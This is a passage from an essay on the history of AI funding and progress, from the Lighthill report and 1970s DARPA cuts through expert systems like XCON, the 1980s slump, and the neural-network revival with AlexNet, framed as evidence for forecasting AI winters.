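The computers of 1970 were far too slow to examine a million positions a second. Even making a computer a thousand times faster would let the program search only about two moves deeper in the same time. A genuine demonstration on a small problem could therefore provide little evidence about larger ones.

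The standard remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising possibilities. If a chess program considers only the six best-looking moves in each position, searching ten moves ahead takes about a minute instead of 87 years. But the right move may not be among the six. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, noted in 1974 that most mistakes by chess programs came from failing to examine a line of play.

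The outlook worsened during the 1970s, when computer scientists proved that many central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing were "NP-complete" or harder. For the hardest cases of NP-complete problems, the computing time of every known method grows explosively with the size of the problem. According to Haigh, these results ended hopes of an ingenious breakthrough and left researchers with methods that worked on only some cases.

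People who start from current progress blame the failures of this period on weak computers, and computer chess partly supports this view. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching up to 200 million positions a second, with good heuristics to narrow the search. But chess has fixed rules and a small board. Researchers also hoped to solve open-ended problems, such as getting a robot to act sensibly in an ordinary room. Faster search would not have been enough for these, because nobody knew how to describe the room and the possible actions in a form a program could search.

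### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician and expert on fluid dynamics, for an independent opinion. Lighthill said he had no previous knowledge of AI. He completed his survey in July 1972, and it came out the next year with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

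The council's request to Lighthill was less neutral than it sounded. Donald Michie ran Britain's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. Colleagues there were quarrelling, and researchers were pressing for an American computer. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to make the milder claim that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite strong" and mentions the council's concerns about cost.

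Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, such as recognising printed characters or working out chemical structures.
- Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system.
- Category B was a "bridge" between them, which he identified with building robots that imitate human abilities without doing useful work.

He thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He considered B a failure and saw no good reason to support it. Because B was what held AI together as a subject, he was in effect saying that AI was not a subject. He also argued that the combinatorial explosion had cancelled out the benefits of faster computers in theorem proving, and the chess figures above support this.

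He praised one program in category B, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which carried out typed English instructions about a set of toy blocks, but he warned against generalizing from one success. His caution was reasonable, because attempts to extend the program to wider subjects ran into the same growth in the number of possibilities.

McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that the three categories left out the field's main purpose, which was to understand how to represent information and solve problems, whether a person, an animal or a machine does it. He wrote that chess needs some form of looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He also replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics existed to reduce it.

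That shows Lighthill had discovered nothing new, but it doesn't answer his criticism, because researchers can know about a problem for twenty years without solving it. McCarthy acknowledged other faults in the field. He complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He also admitted that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had made predictions that failed because the schemes were wrong. Overall, he judged AI "only moderately successful", with solid progress coming faster than in most social sciences but slower than in many physical ones.

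The British government ended support for AI at all but two or three universities, and the academic establishment lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had written one of the four replies to Lighthill and basically agreed with him. According to Agar, Needham co-wrote a review in 1982 that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill maintained that year that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by sidelining Michie.

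A forecaster can count the British cuts after the Lighthill report as a funding collapse in one country. They are weaker evidence that disappointing results cause such collapses, because a dispute over one laboratory also contributed, and because Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. A reviewer who shared McCarthy's view of science could have recommended more money for the same programs.

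### The change in US defence funding

American AI depended heavily on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. It chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not ask them to deliver anything specific. Haigh calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions.

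During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over university research. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted defence money to work with a direct military purpose, and according to Haigh, a 1973 law explicitly applied this restriction to ARPA. The agency, renamed DARPA, began to attach more conditions to its grants. Responsibility for basic research shifted towards the National Science Foundation, a much less important funder of AI.

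Congress would have had the same reason to pass this law if AI had been meeting all its targets. A forecaster who attributes the mid-1970s cuts entirely to AI's results is treating an argument about universities and the Vietnam War as evidence about AI's progress.

Disappointment also contributed to the cuts. DARPA had hoped for a system that could take spoken commands from pilots, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced one that recognised speech only if the words came in particular orders. DARPA ended the contract, which was worth $3 million a year. Hans Moravec recalled that some DARPA staff wanted to teach researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts to almost nothing. The effects of the law and the disappointment are hard to separate, because a funder that has to justify each project by its military use will lose patience sooner with projects that have none to show.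 However, companies later used some of the same speech recognition techniques in successful products.

### Haigh's case against a first winter

An AI winter in the 1970s should have reduced the number of people interested in the field. Haigh looked for a fall in two places and found none.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest American society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew about 23% a year during what people usually describe as the worst of the winter, compared with about 19% a year before it. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the rise wasn't just a result of computing becoming more popular. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

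Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer to chart how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in a large collection of books. Its use stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. Other evidence also suggests growing interest in the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979.

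This is good evidence that interest in AI grew, but not that funding or progress did. Joining SIGART cost a student or programmer very little. Mentions in books include attacks on AI, several of which were published in the 1970s. Neither measure would show whether researchers were working on smaller grants, or whether the field had grown without getting closer to its goals.

Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. They received so much of the money that their losses could have greatly reduced the field's total funding while affecting few of its members. For example, if three laboratories received 70% of the money and employed 10% of the people, halving their budgets would cut the field's funding by 35%, even if the other 90% of researchers were unaffected. Haigh suspects that the idea of a winter survived partly because people from the leading laboratories were the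 most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

A reliable series of total spending on AI in the 1970s would do much to settle whether there was a winter. The closest substitute is Nilsson's account of a boom from 1975. According to Muehlhauser, Nilsson thought that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report had caused difficulties for basic research, but that the promise of useful applications had sustained overall funding from government and industry. Nilsson worked at SRI, one of the laboratories that depended on defence money, so he was well placed to notice a collapse, but he was writing more than thirty years later about a period in which his own field had done well.

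Danny Hillis, who later founded a supercomputer company, remembered "explosive growth" at the MIT laboratory in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger tasks. If his memory is typical, the technical disappointment at MIT came after the funding cuts it supposedly caused.

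Across the whole field, interest clearly rose and funding may not have fallen much, so Haigh is probably right that there was no general winter in the 1970s. But his evidence doesn't show that AI was making good progress, and he says himself that the approaches of the time conspicuously failed to deliver what Herbert Simon had promised.

### Dreyfus's critique of 1965

Dreyfus published his first major attack on AI, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1965. That was a year before the ALPAC report and eight years before Lighthill's, so he had no winter to cite. He observed that work on games, translation and pattern recognition had started quickly and then slowed, but most of his argument was about how the programs worked and how people do the same things.

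Chess programs of the time counted through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that a good player first notices that one part of the board looks promising and only then starts to count. Similarly, a reader uses context to settle what a word means without going through every definition. Programs that followed explicit rules lacked these abilities, and he thought that adding more rules would not provide them. The obstacles he described stopped machine translation and general problem solving over the next decade.

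Muehlhauser concluded that the Dreyfus report's criticisms of 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", although before reading it he had expected to agree with the historians who dismiss Dreyfus as badly informed. He found that AI researchers had hardly responded to the report, and that those who did often misrepresented it. He also noted that Dreyfus was careless with language and often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Many of those claims are now false if read literally, which helps explain why people still disagree about how accurate Dreyfus was.

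Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reached similar conclusions from inside computer science. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function and no single component had a simple job. Neural networks work in much the same way. In 1963 he called research on them important in the long run, but he expected no spectacular results for a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

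Dreyfus and Shannon both took an inside view. They were sceptical because of specific things that the programs of their time could not do, and they did not need a record of past failures. Their success is a much stronger reason to look for equally specific weaknesses in today's systems than to move every forecast later because past ones were too early.

Some early critics did less well, and they are easy to forget. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that a theorem about the limits of formal logic ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because Taube never explained why the same theorem wouldn't rule out intelligent brains. Muehlhauser also thinks that if he had been studying the subject in the 1960s, he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours, but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

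### What to count

The right way to count this period depends on the event that a forecaster is trying to predict.

| Episode | What happened to the money | What happened to ability | What it can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | Government support largely ended after 1966 | Quality stayed poor, though some systems remained in use | A funding collapse in one branch |
| Perceptrons | Support nearly vanished after 1969 | The simplest kind reached a proven limit | A funding collapse and a stall in one approach |
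| British AI | Most universities lost support after 1973 | General-purpose programs and robots disappointed | A funding collapse in one country |
| US defence laboratories | Some large contracts ended and conditions tightened | Results were mixed | Partly a political shock |
| AI as a whole, 1974–1980 | Uncertain, and possibly steady | General problem solving stalled while narrower programs improved | A partial capability stall, but a doubtful winter |

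The 1970s should count as less than one full case in a forecast of whether worldwide spending on AI will collapse. Leaving them out reduces the usual total of two winters to one. Forecasters shouldn't compensate by counting each local collapse as a separate winter, because the British and American cuts overlapped and a collapse in one country or one branch of AI is a much smaller event than a worldwide one. The local cases are relevant to forecasting whether a branch that relies on one or two funders will lose its money, which happened several times in about ten years.

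The period is better evidence about ability. By the end of the 1970s, according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the intelligent machine "seemed no closer" than it had a decade earlier. Hand-written translation rules, single-layer perceptrons and general-purpose search had all produced impressive demonstrations, but none led directly to human-level AI. So it is reasonable to give any leading approach a substantial chance of falling short. These failures can't show how large that chance is for a particular approach, because every approach before the first successful one will have failed, whether success is five years away or fifty.

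## The expert-systems boom, its collapse, and the return of neural networks

During the 1970s, many AI researchers gave up on general-purpose search and concluded that a program needs extensive knowledge of one subject. Their work led to expert systems, the biggest AI boom of the twentieth century, and then a slump that even Haigh, who denies that the 1970s had a winter, accepts as real. That slump is the best precedent for people who expect another winter. But neural networks developed during it, so people who distrust talk of winters can cite it too.

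### How an expert system works

Suppose a garage wants a program that diagnoses cars that won't start. Three of its rules might be:

1. If the starter motor turns slowly and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then the battery is worn out.
3. If the battery is worn out, then recommend a new battery.

A mechanic types in that the starter motor turns slowly, the headlights are dim and the battery is six years old. The inference engine, the part of the program that applies the rules, compares these facts with the "if" part of each rule. Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "the battery is flat" to its list of facts. Rule 2 now matches and adds "the battery is worn out", and rule 3 produces the recommendation. If the mechanic asks why, the program can list the three rules it used.

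The engine contains no facts about cars, so it could diagnose boilers with a different set of rules. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford removed the medical rules from Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and kept the rest as Emycin, an empty "shell" for other subjects. Keeping knowledge separate from the engine also lets people use that knowledge in new ways. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives the example of a payroll program. An ordinary one calculates this month's tax, while a knowledge-based one could also work out how the tax would change with two more deductions.

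The same three rules show the weakness of the approach. If the headlights are dim because they are covered in mud, and the motor turns slowly because the oil is cold and thick, the program will still recommend a new battery. A mechanic would see the mud, but the program has no rule about mud and cannot detect that one is missing.

Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how specialists called knowledge engineers wrote the rules. They interviewed experts, turned the answers into draft rules, and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

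### XCON

The most famous expert system was XCON, originally named R1, at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from about 400 components for one model of computer. Most orders were one of a kind, and about a fifth lacked something the other parts needed. DEC had tried and failed to automate order checking with ordinary programs. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the critic of wishful mnemonics).

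In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott describes spending several days at DEC, taking home two manuals, and writing a prototype of the program that handled simple orders after about three months of work. A typical rule was very specific. One had eight conditions, and its only conclusion was that it was time to check whether a certain circuit board had enough panel space.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
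|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype that configured simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Version that DEC tested |
| June 1980 | About 500 | Rewritten version with less duplication |
| December 1980 | About 850 | Version with several new abilities |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Version that covered all of DEC's VAX-11 computers |

Histories often say the first release had 480 rules, which counts only the rules about configuring computers and leaves out the more general ones.

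John McDermott guessed that the prototype already had half the knowledge it needed. It had about a third, and the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts couldn't just list those cases, because they remembered most of them only when they saw the program get one wrong. This is a measured example of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, although the remaining work took only five months and McDermott met his deadline with a day and a half to spare.

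In autumn 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at DEC expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. Instead, between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, wrong input, and mistaken complaints. So about 32% of orders had a real problem, and about 16% had problems caused by wrong or missing rules. The 50 test orders had been too few to show how much customers' orders varied.

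The program did become reliable. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Estimates of its savings vary. Haigh writes that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system, and the University of Auckland also reports DEC's figure as $40 million a year. Middlesex University's estimate is $25 million a year, which may cover an earlier year or XCON alone. Some accounts spread $40 million over six years, but the yearly figure has better support. All these figures seem to come from DEC, which had a reason to advertise its success because it also sold computers to AI researchers.

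The difference matters because XCON took many people to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost the company $150,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the total was about $9 million a year. That is far less than savings of $40 million a year, but more than the $7 million a year that the six-year version implies.

Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest expense of any expert system, as he explains in *R1 And Beyond*. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over XCON. The company later set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train people to support such programs.

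Each rule is easy to write, but it can affect the others. When two rules both matched, XCON's software applied the more specific one, so a new rule could stop an old one from ever applying in some situations. With 250 rules, there are about 31,000 pairs that might interfere, and with 2,500 rules, about 3.1 million. Most pairs never interact, but whoever maintains the rules has to know which ones do.

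### Where the money came from

XCON made expert systems look like a proven product. Companies could hope to replace scarce, expensive specialists with software, and start-ups appeared to sell them shells, consulting and programming tools. Peter Hart, who co-founded one, recalled that a new firm seemed to form every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies and John McDermott founded another.

Two companies grew out of MIT to sell Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp fast. Lisp was the favourite programming language of American AI researchers, but it ran slowly on most computers of the time.

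Governments provided much of the rest of the money, partly out of fear of one another.

| Programme | Began | Money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | Early 1980s | About $850 million set aside | Computers that hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Military uses of AI, including self-driving vehicles, and faster computers |
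| Alvey, Britain | 1983 | £350 million | Research on advanced computing, including AI |

After Japan launched its programme, Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for heavy government investment in expert systems. He warned that without it Japan would overtake American computing, as it had overtaken American television and motorcycle makers. Britain also responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, which brought substantial funding back to British AI a decade after the Lighthill report.

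The American programme assumed that existing methods in expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers got faster. John McDermott's account of XCON gave reason to doubt this. In 1980 XCON took about 15 minutes of computer time per order, and he expected a new version of the software to cut that to a minute and a half. Faster processing made XCON more convenient, but people still had to supply the rules it lacked.

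### The 1984 panel

In 1984, when spending was still rising, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual meeting on whether expectations had become too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott opened with a worst case for the next five years, which he said some people were calling the "AI Winter". Most of it came true, although some parts took longer.

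| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles fail and Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA dropped its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and cut its AI research |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing | The project ended in 1992 with its main goals unmet, but Japan kept funding computing research |
| Every start-up fails | Most Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s, while a few software firms survived in other markets |
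| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get but did not disappear |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

He thought neither the scenario nor "even a milder version of it" was very likely, and said he was raising it so that researchers would discipline themselves and educate the public.

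The other speakers disagreed about what would happen, mostly for reasons that forecasters still give. Roger Schank of Yale worried about big companies, which were filling AI groups with people who had little training. He thought that when those groups disappointed the companies, their presidents would complain to senior people in the Defense Department. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems, but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. When someone asked whether DARPA might abandon AI projects as it had abandoned speech recognition in the 1970s, he put the chances at "nil".

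John McDermott described four kinds of false expectation customers might have, such as thinking that AI systems never make mistakes or that anyone can build one after a day's training. In each case, he thought customers would learn and carry on because the systems would still be useful. An audience member then asked him to name successful systems other than his own. He named several but admitted he didn't know how much their owners used them or how much the systems saved.

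Part of the argument was about reference classes, though nobody used the term. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University rejected the comparison with machine translation because he thought machine translation had rested on too few ideas. He preferred the comparison with biotechnology, where people had made incredible claims and the companies had not gone bankrupt. He expected an "AI dusk". A mathematician in the audience chose a broader class, high-technology fields, which he said go through booms and busts. He said mathematics departments couldn't train PhDs fast enough in the early 1960s and had produced too many by the end of the decade. He thought AI was in a slight boom and a bust might follow, that many people in the room might lose their jobs, and that the field would survive and grow.

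His forecast was the best of the session, and it came from the outside view. It gave no date and was about jobs and money, so it counts as a success for using history to forecast the AI market, not AI's abilities. Ohlander knew DARPA's budget in much more detail and was right about the shakeout in industry, but he was wrong about the budget.

### Why the boom ended

Three things went wrong at about the same time, and each has a different bearing on how well AI worked.

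Companies found that expert systems cost too much to maintain. They had bought the software to save on experts, but then had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, at wages pushed up by a shortage of them. DEC could afford this because it processed so many orders. A company a tenth of its size might have saved $4 million a year with a similar system, but if its product range needed even half as many maintainers, they would have cost slightly more than that at the illustrative salary above. The programs also stayed brittle, meaning they could make absurd mistakes on any case their developers hadn't foreseen. These failures of the technology are evidence that hand-written rules were not leading to more general AI.

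The market for Lisp machines collapsed for another reason. Sun Microsystems and others sold ordinary workstations in larger numbers and improved them quickly, and by 1987 some of these ran Lisp just as well as the specialised machines and cost much less. A business worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. The collapse ruined investors, but the same AI programs could now run on cheaper computers. The crash of 1987 reflected a change in hardware, so a forecaster would be wrong to treat it as evidence that AI had stopped improving.

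Government programmes missed their targets, and the people who ran them also changed their minds. Under Strategic Computing, speech recognition went well but other projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration was already cutting budgets. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the agency should "surf", not "dog paddle", and did not believe AI was the next wave. DARPA turned to high-performance numerical computing. Japan's project had relied on special machines for running logic programs, but ordinary computers overtook them, much as they had overtaken Lisp machines.

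Some of the American-funded work proved useful after the cuts. DARPA had also funded research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, which became a foundation for later driverless cars. DART, a logistics program introduced in 1991, reportedly saved the military as much by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. The funders who left were right that the programme would miss its main goals, but they probably underestimated its value.

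Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both led to impressive prototypes and Turing Awards. Start-ups with close ties to universities sold both as software platforms. Almost every large organisation came to rely on relational databases, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the world's most successful companies.

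Expert systems and databases both had excitement, academic founders and untested claims, so these can't explain why only expert systems failed. Haigh thinks they failed because most companies struggled to build the skills they required. The two products also differed in how customers filled them. A database maker could sell the same product to a bank and an airline, whose employees filled it with records as part of their normal work. An expert-system shell was just as reusable, but each customer had to pay specialists to write its contents and keep rewriting them. Someone trying to predict in 1985 which product would last would have learned more from looking at the work each new customer had to do than from looking at how excited people were.

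### How long the slump lasted

Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999, and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. By this measure the slump lasted about 25 years, whereas the usual dates for the second winter give 6 or 13 years.

Other signs point to a long decline. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in books had fallen to less than a third of their peak rate and were still falling. No AI researcher won a Turing Award from 1995 to 2010.

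These measures track interest, not how much money researchers had. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. The losses fell mainly on companies, and on graduate students and young researchers who depended on grants. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose during the late 1980s and early 1990s. Attendance at conferences with "artificial intelligence" in their names is also a poor guide to progress, because many of the people doing the most important work had stopped using the term.

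### Work under other names

At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said his group was already using the term "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". This kind of renaming became common after the crash. Companies kept many rule-based programs and called them business logic. Rules also became central to network security, where a program might block any computer that fails to log in too many times.

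Speech recognition made the most striking progress. Machine translation had failed because programs lacked knowledge of the world, and many researchers had thought speech recognition would require the same sort of knowledge. A standard example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A listener knows that fruit flies exist and time flies don't, and researchers assumed that a program would have to know this too.

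Fred Jelinek's group at IBM ignored the problem and counted words. Their programs chose the most likely words for a given sound using this relation:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term on the right measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how common that sequence of words is in a large collection of text. "To" and "two" sound the same, so the first term can't distinguish them. But if "to" follows "I want" 30% of the time and "two" follows it 0.3% of the time, the program scores "to" a hundred times higher. If the next word is "tickets", "two" can score higher instead, without anyone having to write a rule about grammar or meaning.

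The group needed a huge amount of text, which was hard to find before the web. Much of what they used came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 they could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but each sentence took a mainframe all night. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful. Apple's Siri brought the same basic approach to phones in 2011.

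So a major advance in speech recognition, a problem that DARPA had treated as AI and had given up on in the 1970s, came during the AI winter. IBM didn't classify Jelinek's work as AI, so somebody tracking "AI" in those years could easily have missed it. The advance also showed that a program could transcribe speech without understanding it. The sceptics were right that nobody could write down enough knowledge for a program to understand speech, but it was a common mistake at the time to infer that programs therefore couldn't transcribe it.

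Other researchers changed what they meant by AI. Judea Pearl developed networks that update probabilities as evidence arrives, whereas most rule-based systems used fixed certainties. His 1988 book helped make probability central to the field. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard, gave these methods special attention.

### Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

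Neural networks had almost vanished from computer science by the early 1980s. A 1983 AI textbook gave them two sentences, which said that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success.

Researchers still faced the problem that had stopped work on perceptrons, which was how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections. When such a network gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious which connections caused the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that popularised a solution called backpropagation.

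Backpropagation works out how much each connection influenced the answer, starting from the output and moving backwards. In a tiny network, one input might pass through two connections in turn. If the input is 1 and the connrection strengths are 0.5 and 0.4, the output is 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This example leaves out the extra step that real units apply to their sums. If the output should be 1.0, it is too low by 0.8.

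1. Increasing the second strength by a small amount raises the output by 0.5 times that amount, because the signal arriving there is 0.5.
2. Increasing the first strength raises the output by 0.4 times the amount, because everything from the first connection passes through the second.
3. The procedure changes each strength by its influence times the error times a step size, here 0.5. The second strength rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, to 0.6. The first rises by 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16, to 0.66.
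4. The new output is 0.66 × 0.6, or about 0.4, which is closer to 1.0.

In a large network, the computer does this for every connection at once and repeats it over many examples. To find the influence of an early connection on the output, it multiplies the influences along each path between them, then adds the products for all the paths.

Backpropagation soon led to a useful product. In the mid-1980s, Bell Labs began training networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio helped create the technology, which NCR built into cheque-reading machines in 1996. Haigh, who studied at the University of Manchester, remembers neural networks being an exciting new subject there in the mid-1990s.

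The revival of the 1990s then faded. Neural networks needed more examples and computing power than most researchers had, and on small datasets other methods often did as well and were easier to train. Deep networks were also hard to train because each layer of the usual units multiplied the influence of earlier connections by at most 0.25. Over eight layers, that comes to at most 0.25^8, or about 0.000015, so the first layers learned almost nothing unless large connection strengths made up for it.

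A few groups kept working on neural networks, mostly outside the leading American AI laboratories. Hinton worked in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal, LeCun eventually in New York and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. Many of these researchers preferred terms such as machine learning, and their main conference, which began in 1987, later became much larger than the American AI association's.

Neural networks' results improved before the public noticed. In 2009 Hinton started a project at Microsoft to apply neural networks to speech. Within months, he and two students matched a system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a competition in which each program had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of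 the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, although other teams had spent years refining methods designed for images. Within a few years neural networks had become the leading approach to AI.

### What data and computing added

AlexNet was a larger version of an existing kind of network. Its training procedure dated from 1986, and LeCun had already used its basic design, in which the same small detectors scan every part of an image, to read digits. The table compares AlexNet with LeCun's best-known digit reader.

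| | LeCun's digit reader, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell 10 digits apart | Tell 1,000 kinds of object apart |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Adjustable numbers in the network | About 60,000 | About 60 million |
| Training time | 2–3 days on one processor | 5–6 days on two graphics chips |

Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1998. Training it took very roughly 500,000 trillion calculations, and a processor like the one behind the digit reader might have done 100 million a second in practice, so training would have taken about 150 years. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, cutting that to six days would take about 20 years. Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at the same time, made six-day training possible after 14 years.

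Researchers also lacked a large set of labeled photographs. ImageNet's creators built one by collecting photographs from the web and paying people online to label them, which would have been close to impossible in 1998.

Better methods also contributed, alongside more data and computing power. AlexNet used a simpler kind of unit that mostly avoids the shrinking influence described above. It was also trained with random units switched off, which helped stop the network from merely memorising its examples. But neither idea would have been much use with the computers and data of the 1990s, so "right but too early" fairly describes neural networks in those years.

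This is the best historical support for the claim that earlier AI failed because computers were too weak. It also shows why the claim was hard to use for forecasting. A forecaster in 1998 could have predicted quite well how fast computers would improve, but nobody knew how much computing a neural network would need to recognise ordinary photographs, or whether any amount would be enough.

### Early or simply wrong

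The record of each approach at the time was a poor guide to its future. In 1985, a working expert system was producing large savings, investment was rapid and governments were competing to spend more, but a careful observer who concluded that rules were the way forward would have been wrong. It would also have been wrong to dismiss neural networks in 2005, when they were a sixty-year-old idea with one modest commercial success.

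More effort did not rescue the symbolic approach. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that the first stage would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has about 30 million rules, more than ten thousand times as many as XCON, but it has not reached that goal, partly because its builders could not make so much knowledge consistent. Neural networks improved dramatically when given about a thousand times as many adjustable numbers and far more data.

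How much an approach improves with extra resources is therefore a better guide to its prospects than its age, reputation or funding. By this test, expert systems already looked doubtful in the early 1980s, because each gain needed more work from specialists. The test could not have identified neural networks as promising in the 1990s, because nobody had the resources to try it. People who study today's scaling laws can apply it directly, but it can't show them how far the improvement will go.

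Most neglected ideas do not come back, although their defenders often cite neural networks as one that did. A 1996 textbook listed three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks, and artificial life, the attempt to produce intelligence by imitating evolution and simple organisms. Only neural networks led to today's systems. Genetic algorithms, which search for better solutions by recombining good ones, were also fashionable then and remain a specialised tool. The return of neural networks therefore supports giving some probability to a surprise from outside the leading approach, but very little to any particular candidate.

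Neural networks also benefited from video-game players, who paid for the development of the graphics chips that trained AlexNet, so the hardware kept improving while interest in AI was low. AI might lack that support in another slump because chip research now depends so much on AI sales.

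## How wrong past forecasts were, and in which direction

Some past AI forecasts were too early and others too late. Some of the founders of AI expected human-level machines by about 1980, a mistake that people who start from history can point to. People who start from current progress can point instead to the AI researchers who said in the summer of 2022 that certain tasks were four to ten years away, three months before ChatGPT did them. A forecaster who wants to correct for past mistakes has to work out which ones are relevant.

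### The early predictions in context

| Forecaster | Year | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer as world chess champion, and computer music that critics admire | Within 10 years |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | Within 20 years |
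| Good | 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| Good | 1970 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, kept revising his forecast. Between 1959 and 1970 it moved from about 1979 to about 1994, more than a year for every year that passed.

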